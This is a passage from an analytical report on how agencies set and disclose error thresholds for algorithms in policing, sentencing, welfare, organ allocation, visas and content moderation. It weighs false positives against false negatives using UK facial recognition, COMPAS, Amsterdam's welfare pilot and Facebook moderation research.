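At a threshold of 0.8, when the person was not in the database, the software returned a wrong match in 5.5% of searches for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. The rate for Black women was about a hundred times the rate for white women.

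| Person searched for | Wrong match at 0.70 | Wrong match at 0.80 | Right person found at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 90.5% |

These errors harm people in the database who look like the unknown person in the CCTV still, and who usually belong to the same ethnic group and sex. A threshold of 0.9 removed the wrong matches for every group but left a different inequality, because the software then found 87% of the Black volunteers in the database, 91% of the white ones and 98% of the Asian ones. A missed match may let a burglar escape or leave a missing person unidentified, since police use the system for both kinds of case.

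### A threshold raised and lowered in private

In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2026) said her department received the laboratory's first findings in March 2024. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, uses internal documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council to report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and that the council ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave them little of use, and in October the council restored the old threshold.

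It is hard to tell from those percentages what the police had lost. Suppose they had raised the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, and real searches behaved like the laboratory's. For 56% of searches to return a match at 0.8, about 55% would have to be for people who were in the database. At 0.9, about 51% of searches would then have returned a match, far more than 14%.

Real searches must therefore differ from the test in an important way. CCTV stills are often blurred, which could push the scores of genuine matches below 0.9. The national database is also about 100 times as large as the test database, so it contains many more lookalikes, and the old threshold may have let through many wrong matches. If blurred images were the main cause of the lost leads, the higher threshold kept the police from finding real suspects, but if lookalikes were, it mostly spared innocent people. The police would have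 had to check how many of the lost leads were correct to find out which, but the forces' complaint was about the number of leads.

After the story came out, the police chiefs' lead for the database told DESIblitz that the council had not taken the decision lightly and had made it "to best protect the public from those who could cause harm". This statement ranks the errors in words and gives a reason, much like the statements that de Fine Licht's participants received well. But it came more than a year after the decision, and only because journalists had obtained the documents.

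The Home Office and the council still refused to say which threshold was in use. But the Home Office had already reported in its summary that, at the setting police used, the software found the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the test database. The laboratory's results suggest that this setting was about 0.8 or lower. At 0.8, nearly one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned a wrong match, and at 0.7 more than seven in ten did. In its summary, the Home Office described the software as more likely to include some groups incorrectly "in a limited set of circumstances".

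The risk of gaming is a poor reason for this refusal. A burglar who learns that the threshold is 0.8 still can't see his own score, and the obvious way to lower it is to cover his face, which he already has reason to do.

### What publication changed

The Home Office published the laboratory's report on 4 December 2025. The next day the data protection regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. By then the Home Office had known for about 20 months and its ministers for more than a year. The police were formally accountable to the regulator throughout, but the regulator could not question a decision it did not know about.

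After publication, two of the elected commissioners who supervise police forces said in a statement for their association, the APCC, that police had been using the technology "without adequate safeguards in place". The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate whether the bias had affected anyone. In March 2026, the ICO said in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that it was still discussing the bias with the Home Office.

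According to the council's documents, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. Two months later, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away, and held him for nearly ten hours. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that Choudhury thought the man in the footage looked about ten years younger than him. His photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him once before, in 2021. Thames Valley Police conceded to him that biased technology might have led to the arrest, but denied that the arrest was unlawful, because officers had compared the faces themselves and thought they matched. Choudhury is seeking damages and can now cite official error rates that nobody outside government and the police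 had seen when the council lowered the threshold.

The force answered that human checks would catch the software's mistakes, which was also the official defence of the lower threshold. The inspectorate reported on those checks in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, inspectors met investigators who didn't know that a match was intelligence and needed further enquiries. Some investigators had acted without enough corroboration, and in a small number of cases officers had relied too heavily on matches. The software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. A threshold that is safe with careful checking may not be safe with the checking officers actually do, so an honest statement of this tradeoff would have to include how often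 officers catch a wrong match.

There is no public sign that the police have become stricter. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, a company that sells face-matching software, cites the inspectorate's report for a figure of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. The 74% may not be measured in the same way as the earlier 56%, and most of that year came before publication.

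A new algorithm from another company, Idemia, is the change most likely to reduce errors. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that this software has settings that combine high accuracy with no significant difference between demographic groups. A better algorithm can spare the police much of the tradeoff they faced in 2024. But the same document leaves later changes to the settings to the police "as a matter of operational policy", so chiefs could again lower a threshold without telling the public.

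Ministers may restrict that freedom. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises a statute and an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. If forces had been required to report every threshold change to such a body, it would have known about the 2024 reversal within weeks, even if the threshold itself had stayed confidential.

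### Live facial recognition in London

The Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition is much easier to examine. Software compares the faces of passers-by, captured by street cameras, with a watchlist of wanted people, and officers nearby decide whether to stop anyone it flags. Parliament's science office, POST, gives the threshold as 0.6 and reports that 2,067 of the force's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, leading to 962 arrests. Scores from different algorithms aren't comparable, so 0.6 here is not necessarily more lenient than 0.8 on the national database.

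POST puts the rate of false positives at 0.0003%, which implies that the ten false alerts came from more than three million scanned faces. About one alert in 200 was wrong, which is the more useful figure for someone whom officers have just stopped. Police in Western Australia counted nine incorrect alerts in a trial that scanned 1.38 million faces, and according to Bot Mutiny a civil liberties group disputes how they calculated the error rate. Neither force's count includes wanted people whom the cameras failed to recognise, so the public has figures for only one of the two kinds of error.

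London's facial recognition system mistook Shaun Thompson, a community worker, for his brother, who was on the watchlist. The law firm CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* recounts that officers threatened to arrest Thompson when he refused to give his fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy in court and lost in April 2026. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, explains that the judges had to decide whether the policy was clear and foreseeable enough to justify interfering with people's rights. That test gives a force a legal reason to write its rules down, but a policy that balances errors poorly can still pass it. The court also heard little about whether errors fall unequally on different groups. Biometric Update's *London police win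 legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* quotes the court's remark that the risk of racial discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted".

Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that Essex Police suspended its cameras after academics found them significantly more likely to identify Black people than members of other ethnic groups.

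London's low number of false alerts doesn't show that openness reduces errors, because a watchlist is far smaller than a database of 19 million photographs and the two systems use different software. The causation may even run the other way, since a force with ten false alerts a year has little to fear from publishing the number. Since a 2020 court ruling, police have also had to tell the public when they use live cameras, but not when they search old footage. To isolate the effect of publication, researchers would need to compare similar forces that use the same software, only some of which publish their thresholds and error rates. The Home Office could make this possible by having forces start publishing at different times when it introduces the new algorithm.

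### Agencies that chose a ratio first

In the British case, officials set a threshold and found out about its errors later. The statistician Richard Berk first asks the agency that will use a forecast how much worse one kind of error is than the other, then builds the forecast to match. In *Forecasting Murder within a Population of Probationers and Parolees* (2009), Berk and colleagues used this approach with Philadelphia's probation department, which wanted to know which of its offenders were likely to be charged with murder or attempted murder. Under the agreed ratio, missing such an offender counted as ten times as bad as wrongly flagging someone else.

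Berk, Sorenson and Barnes (2016) used the same ratio in *Forecasting Domestic Violence*, a study of people arrested for domestic violence whom magistrates had to release or detain. About 20% of those released were arrested for domestic violence again within two years. The study estimated that this figure could fall to 10% if magistrates released only those the forecast classed as safe.

Berk usually adjusts his models until the test cases contain about the chosen number of false positives for each false negative. Consider a group of 1,000 people, 200 of whom would be arrested again if released. If the ratio is exactly ten to one and 10% of those released are arrested again, magistrates would release about 421 people and detain 579. About 421 of those detained would not have been arrested again. Without knowing the ratio, a magistrate told that the forecast could halve repeat arrests might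 not guess that nearly three-quarters of the detentions would be unnecessary.

Berk's method also treats the cost ratio and the ratio of errors as the same thing, although DeKay distinguished them. A department that considers a false negative ten times as bad as a false positive should flag anyone whose risk is above 9%, but a department that insists on ten false positives for each false negative may end up with a different threshold. The officials who chose "ten to one" may not have known which of these they were choosing. Still, they were asked to choose, and critics know which figure to dispute.

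Custody officers at Durham Constabulary in north-east England used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, or HART, to help decide which suspects could join a rehabilitation programme instead of facing prosecution. Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment Policing Models*. The developers trained the tool on about 104,000 custody records from 2008 to 2012. It sorted suspects by whether they were likely to commit a serious offence, only a lesser offence, or no offence within two years. The developers and senior officers deliberately designed it to favour "cautious" errors, which overstate a suspect's risk, over "dangerous" ones, which understate it.

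This preference disadvantaged suspects, because only those in the middle group were eligible for the programme. A suspect whom the tool wrongly rated high risk could lose the chance to avoid a criminal record.

The tool's accuracy was hard to understand even though Durham was open about its preference. The BBC reported in 2017 that the tool's low-risk forecasts had been right 98% of the time and its high-risk forecasts 88% of the time. Oswald and colleagues put its overall accuracy on later cases at about 63%. The most likely explanation is that the higher figures counted only the worst errors, those that confused high risk with low risk. If so, a high-risk forecast for a suspect who then committed a minor theft would count as correct, even though he should have been eligible for the programme.

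### Unequal error rates and published cut-points

COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, shows that a formula's errors can be found even when its owner keeps it secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis argued that a judge should not have considered his COMPAS score when sentencing him to six years in prison, because the supplier would not reveal how the score weighed the facts about him. Wisconsin's highest court rejected the argument but required that judges receive a written warning with each score. The warning covered the secrecy of the method and concerns about its treatment of minority offenders, but it gave no error rates.

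ProPublica had calculated error rates for Northpointe's risk tool about two months earlier, without seeing its formula. Its reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and looked up who had been charged with new crimes. Among those who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe replied that a high score was about equally likely to be correct for both groups.

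Both sides were correct, because different base rates can produce such a gap, as they did in the welfare office's two districts. In ProPublica's data, about 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 defendants from each group, and in each group it flags 65% of those who will reoffend and 60% of its flags are right. It will correctly flag about 332 black defendants and wrongly flag 221, which is 45% of the 490 who would not reoffend. It will correctly flag about 254 white defendants and wrongly flag 169, which is 28% of the 610 who would not. Alexandra Chouldechova proved in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that an imperfect tool can't equalise all three of these rates across groups when base rates differ.

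Someone therefore has to choose which inequality to accept, and few people outside the field knew this choice existed before ProPublica published its figures. The proof doesn't show that Northpointe's choice was fair. Arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime, so if police watch black neighbourhoods more closely, part of the difference in base rates is due to policing.

The US federal prison system is more open about PATTERN, the tool it uses to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. Under the First Step Act of 2018, prisoners rated as minimum or low risk can use earned credits to leave prison earlier, while those rated as medium or high risk usually can't. The Justice Department publishes the points for each item and the cut-points between categories. In the version introduced in 2022, a man with 39 points on the general scale is low risk and a man with 40 is medium. Prisoners can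 also see from the published points that they can lower their scores by completing programmes, which Congress wanted to encourage.

The department has revised the tool repeatedly. In January 2020, after the public had commented on the first version, it dropped some items and changed the scoring. The Act requires an annual review, and the one published in December 2021 found scoring errors. NPR reported that about 14,000 prisoners were in the wrong category, and that the tool overstated the risk of reoffending for many Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners. The 2022 version corrected the scoring and moved the cut-points.

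Prisoners and their lawyers can check a rating against these documents, which Loomis could not do. But they can't tell from a cut-point of 39 how many harmless prisoners the department is willing to keep in prison to prevent one new crime. To argue about that number, they have to work it out from the error rates in the reviews.

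## Thresholds in triage for care, services and visas

A man in a US federal prison can look up the PATTERN cut-off between low and medium risk, which stays the same until the Justice Department revises it. Many hospitals, shelters and welfare offices cannot publish a cut-off in advance because they rank people and help as many as they can. Their cut-off depends on how many places they have and who else has applied.

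### How a budget moves the cut-off

*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two common ways of allocating scarce places. Under ranking, an agency serves everyone in the top category before it moves to the next. The places usually run out partway through a category, which Moon and Guha call the cutoff category. They assume its members have equal chances of getting the remaining places. Under weighting, the agency reserves a fixed share of the places for each category.

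Suppose a city has 100 supported housing places for 200 applicants, then loses 20 of the places. Its weights reserve 50% of places for high-priority applicants, 30% for medium and 20% for low.

| Priority | Applicants | Chance under ranking, 100 places | Ranking, 80 places | Chance under weighting, 100 places | Weighting, 80 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 100% | 100% | 83% | 67% |
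| Medium | 50 | 80% | 40% | 60% | 48% |
| Low | 90 | 0% | 0% | 22% | 18% |

If a fifth of the places are lost, ranking halves a medium-priority applicant's chances and leaves everyone else's unchanged, while weighting reduces everyone's chances by a fifth.

The cut also changes the errors. Suppose 90% of the high-priority applicants, 60% of the medium and 20% of the low would stay homeless without help, which makes 102 people in all. With 100 places, ranking leaves 24 of them homeless and houses 22 people who would have found housing anyway. With 80 places, it leaves 36 homeless and houses 14 who would have found housing anyway. The cut therefore adds 12 false negatives and removes eight false positives, although nobody has changed the formula or decided that leaving someone homeless matters less. The officials who cut the budget made that tradeoff, though they may have thought of it only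 as a saving.

A published ranking looks the same in both years, so applicants can't see the change. The city could show it by reporting, after each round, how many places it had and the lowest priority or score that got one. A refused applicant would then know whether she was turned down because the city thought she didn't need help or because it had run out of places. Amy, the patient with chest pain whom a full hospital sent home, had no way to tell which reason applied to her.

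Ranking can also create gaps between groups that aren't named in the rule. Moon and Guha used October 2024 shelter figures from a large North American city to calculate what would happen if families came before single adults for permanent housing. With enough housing for 5% of the shelter population, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of other people would get it. The gap is about one percentage point, but a refugee's chance would be 26% higher. Reserving 70% of the housing for families and 30% for single adults would reduce that advantage to 13%. Since the same gap can look small in percentage points and large as a ratio, an owner should publish both groups' rates instead of only the difference.

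### A decade of argument over kidneys

The United States has had a national system for matching donated kidneys to patients for more than 30 years. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the system under a federal contract, must let the public comment on its criteria. Patients, donors and their families must also hold at least a quarter of the seats on its board, according to a talk at Data & Society by David Robinson, the author of *Voices in the Code* (2022), a history of the current rule.

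The network began a review in 2003 because its rule relied mainly on how long patients had waited. Older patients often received kidneys that would outlive them, while younger patients received older kidneys that wore out, so they needed another transplant. The reviewers' first idea was to rank patients by "life years from transplant", meaning how much longer each would live with a particular kidney than on dialysis.

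At a public forum in Dallas in 2007, the formula drew an objection from Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited disease that was slowly destroying his kidneys. He argued that it would punish him for having looked after himself, because he would be older when he needed a transplant. Robinson says that after that meeting the network gave up on a formula based purely on life years. OPTN's *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008) then asked for comments on a score that combined life years with time on dialysis and the quality of the kidney. People at a second forum, in St. Louis in January 2009, strongly opposed this version too, and the network dropped it.

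Accounts differ on why. Robinson credits a published simulation, in which the share of transplants going to people in their twenties tripled and the share going to people over 50 fell by about half. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012) cites complexity. A patient's priority could change greatly from one kidney to the next, and hospitals feared they could not keep every patient's medical tests up to date. Both may have mattered. But hospitals would have faced this problem even if the formula had been secret, whereas older patients could hardly have known how much they stood to lose without the simulation.

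The network's next, simpler plan would have given priority for 80% of kidneys to patients within 15 years of the donor's age, according to OPTN's *Kidney Committee Update*. The other 20% would have been allocated by the quality of the kidney and how long the patient was likely to live. The committee estimated that more than 1,100 kidneys would go to people aged 50 or younger instead of older people. In American Medical News (2011), the ethicist Lainie Friedman Ross called this discrimination and said she did not trust the committee's simulations. A doctor who defended the plan replied that the real ageism was denying a young patient a young kidney and condemning them to a second transplant. The OPTN received 264 comments, and transplant professionals were more likely to support the plan than patients, their families and the general public were.

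Lawyers probably did more than the comments to stop age matching. A committee member told KFF Health News that the Justice Department had warned age matching could be illegal age discrimination, "so we dropped it". Stating the rule openly helped defeat it, because a fixed 15-year limit is much easier to challenge in court than a doctor's habit of favouring the young.

The rule that took effect in December 2014 gives priority for the best fifth of kidneys to the fifth of adults with the longest expected survival. Most other patients depend largely on waiting time. The 2012 proposal listed the points for each factor, including one for each year of waiting and four for having once donated an organ. Anyone could see that the network valued a past donation as much as four years of waiting, and could argue for a different number. The survival estimate still includes age, and Eidelson (2013) notes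 that critics continued to object that the plan discriminated by age. They didn't get the plan changed, but they were able to object before the rule took effect.

This system has no error profile in the usual sense, because there is no agreed fact about who should have received a particular kidney. The network instead published forecasts, such as 8,380 extra years of life annually, and each year it releases data on who receives transplants. Robinson used these data to show that racial gaps in patients' chances of a transplant narrowed greatly after 2014. He attributes much of this to a change in how the network counts waiting time. It now counts from the day a patient begins dialysis, even if the patient joins the list later, which helps people who had trouble getting to a specialist.

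Despite all this openness, the network's rule of offering organs first within local zones got little scrutiny. A patient's zone affected the chance of getting a kidney more than any other factor that should have been irrelevant. Robinson read thousands of pages about the reform and found hardly any discussion of the zones. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued because a lung from nearby New Jersey could go to someone farther away. The network replaced the zones for lungs in less than a week. The decade-long debate over the weights in the kidney formula may have drawn attention away from the zone rule, which was not expressed as a weight.

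Robinson also found the published documents hard to understand without help. In Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), he says a few minutes of conversation with insiders changed his view. Patients who want to dispute a weight may therefore need access to experts as well as the formula.

The network has kept publishing draft weights for kidneys. *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) set out rating scales and weights for a planned replacement and invited comments for two months. The network has consulted the public less carefully on lungs. The board voted on 20 November 2025 to change the lung score, according to a patient's comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. The following February the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) was still asking when the public could comment and when the change would take effect. Patients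 were posting comments by May, after the board had voted.

### Published cut-offs for Austrian job seekers

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, disclosed its thresholds before it put its model into general use. It wanted to focus training and other costly support on the job seekers who would benefit most. In 2018 the research firm that built the model published a description of it. The model rated people's prospects as high if they had at least a 66% chance of working for three months within the next seven, and as low if they had less than a 25% chance of working for six months within the next two years. Everyone else fell into a middle group, which would receive most of the costly support.

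The firm also published a coefficient of −0.14 for being a woman, which in this kind of model multiplies a person's odds of finding work by about 0.87. If a man had a 66% chance, an otherwise identical woman would have about 63%, which would put her in the middle group instead of the high one and could get her more help than he did. But at the lower threshold, a similar coefficient would reduce a 25% chance to about 22% and move her into the group that gets less help.

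Critics called the coefficient discriminatory. Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, replied that the model only reflected disadvantages women already face in the labour market. His reply justifies the forecast but not the lower threshold, because an accurate forecast of discrimination is a poor reason to give its victims less help. Job seekers had little formal say, since the government, employers and unions share the seats on the service's administrative board. Supporters quoted an accuracy of roughly 80% to 85%, which does not distinguish people wrongly predicted to have little chance of finding work from people wrongly predicted to find it without help.

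In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned the AMS from using the model, starting in 2021. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December. In December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside and sent the case back, telling the lower court to establish how far the score would determine what advisers did. The EU Court of Justice had ruled two weeks earlier that producing a score can count as an automated decision if others rely heavily on it.

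These rulings depended on the service's legal authority and the adviser's freedom to disagree, not on whether 25% was the right threshold. Both questions would have arisen even if the model had been secret. Publication probably made the challenge come sooner by giving critics something specific to attack, but it did not lead anyone with power over the model to reconsider the tradeoff.

### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

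Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts the city's attempt to investigate fewer welfare applicants while finding a higher share of incorrect applications. Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to be open about its errors. Its Smart Check model scored applications, and the city planned to investigate those most likely to be incorrect. An investigator can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and more than half of the city's investigations of applications found nothing wrong.

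Officials consulted the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, all of whom approved. They also consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, which persuaded the city to use fewer facts about applicants and to leave out age. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, which it considered disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the council with "valuable input", a description that leaves out its main request.

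Journalists later obtained the code and the test results. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the following figures for the first version of the model. The last row is calculated from the others.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
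| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share missed among those worth investigating | 56% | 41% |

Non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were much more likely to be flagged than their Dutch counterparts, but flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The city decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted every group to bear an equal burden of needless investigations. This made the tradeoff between groups explicit, but it did not settle how many needless investigations the city should accept for each incorrect application it found.

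The second choice was the threshold. The city investigated applications that scored above 0.56, which looks like a slightly better than even chance that an investigation is warranted. But the engineers had trained the model on past investigations, more than half of which had been worthwhile, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose that half the training cases deserved investigation, that only 7% of real cases do, and that nothing else differs. Among 100 training cases with a score of 0.56, 56 deserve investigation and 44 don't. Reweighting these to match the real population turns the 56 into about 8 and the 44 into about 82, so the true chance is about 9%. Investigating at 9% means treating a missed case as about ten times as bad as a needless investigation. These figures are only illustrative, because the 7% is the share caseworkers flagged and not a true base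 rate. Lighthouse Reports also concluded from the pilot's results that the threshold was probably too low.

Before the pilot, the engineers changed how much weight the model gave to past cases from different groups. This almost removed the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants, but it widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong and made the model harsher on full-time parents. The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications worth investigating. The bias also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

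Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found a biased algorithm very difficult to justify and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The project's manager had wanted about another year to improve the model. Openness probably helped to end the pilot, because the city had announced goals that it then failed to meet. But the recipients had rejected the model long before anyone measured its errors, and better results might not have won them over. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* summarises research in which a right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI, whereas the American job seekers valued appeals highly.

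Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate, although the city's own tests had shown that they, too, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that this was also a decision, and that it kept the caseworkers' biases. The city promised a report on bias among caseworkers but has postponed it several times. If officials drop a system after measuring its errors and keep one they have barely examined, other agencies may learn not to measure the errors in their own systems.

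The city's public notice disclosed much less than the city gave the journalists. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official entry for Smart Check, lists the kinds of data the model used and the human checks that followed a flag, but no threshold. It also claims that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do and selects applications better than they can. The city last changed the entry in September 2025. It marks the system as out of use but still includes both claims, which the pilot contradicted.

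### Visa applicants guessing at the rules

Canada's immigration department uses a system that sorts temporary visa applications by complexity. The system can automatically find an applicant eligible, but only an officer can refuse an application. In this report's terms, a false positive is an ineligible applicant whom the system finds eligible, and a false negative is an applicant with a straightforward case whom it leaves to wait for an officer.

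*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared what the department disclosed with what applicants understood. The department had published an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a standard questionnaire that Canadian agencies must complete, along with a review by the National Research Council. The department said it had consulted academics, immigration lawyers and the privacy commissioner's office. The reviewers identified the model as a decision tree and praised it as easy to interpret. They suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the tree because it was easier to explain.

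Unlike officials and reviewers, applicants could not examine how the system sorted them. Only nine of the questionnaire's 65 questions about risk ask for a long answer, and the department gave few details of which facts the system uses or how it separates simple cases from complex ones. The department said it had tested for bias but kept many of the supporting documents private.

Das and colleagues then collected 3,227 posts from Canadian immigration forums on Reddit and studied the roughly 5% that dealt specifically with these visas. Applicants compared their bank balances, family ties and waiting times to work out what the department wanted. One wrote that an officer had refused a friend a transit visa for insufficient funds, although the friend had reported C$1,500 for a four-hour layover. Others asked whether holding an American visa would speed up processing, or whether a family should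 apply together. Das and colleagues warn that such guesswork may lead people to present their circumstances strategically or even misrepresent them, which gives officers more to check and slows later applications.

The posts are weaker evidence about the triage system than about the visa process as a whole. Applicants rarely mentioned algorithms, and people who post on Reddit may be unusually anxious or unlucky. Officers decide every refusal, so a more specific refusal letter would have told the man with the layover how much money was enough, but publishing the triage rules would not have.

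The triage affects applicants most through delay. The department rated the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", but one applicant was pregnant and wanted her parents with her before the birth, and another had a time-limited job offer. A false negative, which sends a routine application to the slower queue, can cause this kind of harm. The department could publish, by applicants' country, how many routine applications end up in that queue and how often it later finds mistakes among automatic approvals. Disclosure in Canada has so far led to neither visible reform nor public rejection, perhaps because the department disclosed its procedures but not the error tradeoff, which people might have disputed.

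### Systems that leave no record

Comparing these four systems with similar ones that stayed secret would help, but secret systems seldom leave the necessary evidence. Amsterdam gave Lighthouse Reports its documents as soon as the journalists asked, whereas they had fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere. Rotterdam told them it had never run code to check whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Even with full access to Rotterdam's and the French agency's files, the journalists would have found no error profile to compare with Amsterdam's.

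The public mostly learns about secret systems when they do serious harm, as when Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. It learns about open ones through ordinary setbacks, such as a pilot that misses its targets. A tally of known failures would therefore leave out secret systems that work well and those that harm people without anyone noticing. Agencies also choose when to be open. Amsterdam readily released its files after working for years to make its model fair, but an agency that suspected its model was biased would have less reason to do so.

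## Thresholds in content moderation

Facebook took action against more than 105 million posts and other items in the last quarter of 2020, about 1.1 million a day, not counting spam and fake accounts. By comparison, Amsterdam tried its welfare model on nearly 1,600 applications. Unlike a shelter, which has a fixed number of places, a social media company can remove as many posts as it likes, so it has to decide how sure its software must be that a post breaks the rules before removing it. Wherever it sets that threshold, it will remove some acceptable posts (false positives) and leave up some that break the rules (false negatives).

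### Wrongful removals and missed harms

In March 2020 Facebook banned advertisements for medical masks to stop people profiting from the pandemic. Its software then blocked volunteers who were sewing masks for hospitals, while scammers' mask advertisements kept running. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, uses this case to argue that critics should ask how many mistakes of each kind are acceptable and which kind Facebook should prefer. She thinks looking for examples of either mistake is the wrong approach, because at Facebook's scale critics will always find both.

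*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) tested hate speech detectors on 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. Native speakers had labelled the tweets, and about 0.29% were hateful. At every threshold tested, the detectors either missed much of the hate or flagged many tweets that weren't hateful. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so removing the 320 highest-scoring tweets out of 10,000 would catch about 15 of the roughly 29 hateful ones and wrongly remove about 305 others. Twitter erred heavily toward leaving hateful tweets up, with 80% of them still online five months later.

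Douek wants platforms to admit that they enforce their rules only with some probability, and to defend the errors they prefer. Platforms already study these errors in private. Facebook took nearly a year to write its ban on white nationalism, largely because it was working out what other speech the ban might cover. She also points out that very short legal deadlines for removal push platforms to remove too much, so lawmakers who set them are also choosing which errors to favor.

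Many people will dislike treating a right to speak as a matter of probability, much as Tribe disliked convicting defendants while openly stating a doubt about their guilt. Douek replies that courts make mistakes too, and that American free speech law has long preferred to tolerate some harmful speech than to silence people who have done nothing wrong. This is a good defence of choosing between errors, but someone whose post the company wrongly removed still needs a way to get it back.

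Douek also worries that companies will use the inevitability of error as an excuse. In 2020 Facebook failed to remove a militia's event page that called for people to bring weapons to a protest in Kenosha, Wisconsin. Mark Zuckerberg called this an "operational mistake", but it later emerged that users had reported the event 455 times, 66% of all event reports that day.

A company can also reduce both kinds of error by paying people to check what the software flags. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that Twitter could have prevented 80% of people's exposure to hate in English for about 1.3% of its annual revenue, if reviewers had checked the highest-scoring tweets first. A company that says it must choose between free speech and safety may therefore be leaving out the option of spending more on review.

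### Reading priorities from a threshold

In the same year as Douek's article, Facebook's researchers published *Fairness On The Ground*, which describes a method for making such choices explicit. Teams list the harms and benefits of each decision, choose how to weigh them, and check whether the system follows that choice. With spam, a wrongful removal mainly hurts the person who posted, while missed spam hurts the people who read it. A platform that considers a wrongful removal ten times as bad as a miss should remove a post only if it is at least 91% likely to be spam, the same threshold that Blackstone's ratio implies for a conviction.

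Many systems were built without such a decision, so the researchers also work backwards from the threshold. They use posts that scored close to it to estimate what share of posts exactly at the threshold break the rules. Low-scoring posts are more common, so a simple average would underestimate this share, and the researchers fit a line through the results instead. If the share is 80%, the platform is in effect treating a wrongful removal as four times as bad as a miss (0.8/0.2). If it is 25%, the platform is treating a miss as three times as bad as a wrongful removal.

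The researchers prefer this measure to error rates for two reasons. A group that posts "Happy birthday!" more often will have a lower false positive rate, even though no detector would have removed those posts. People can also manipulate error rates. If a platform promised to miss the same share of bullying from every group, bullies could flood it with obvious abuse that it was sure to catch, and the platform would then have to be more lenient with their other posts.

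The method can also estimate the priorities of human reviewers, who don't give scores. It assumes that the evidence a reviewer sees follows one bell curve for acceptable posts and another for rule-breaking ones. Suppose 20% of posts break the rules, and a reviewer wrongly removes 5% of acceptable posts and misses 30% of rule-breaking ones. The formula implies that she considers a miss about 1.2 times as bad as a wrongful removal, even though she seems to be protecting speakers.

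All this depends on having correct labels for a sample of posts, which are hard to get when people disagree about what counts as bullying. The ratios in the paper are also only illustrations, so outsiders could learn how Facebook might choose a threshold but not which thresholds it had chosen.

### Lower thresholds in October 2023

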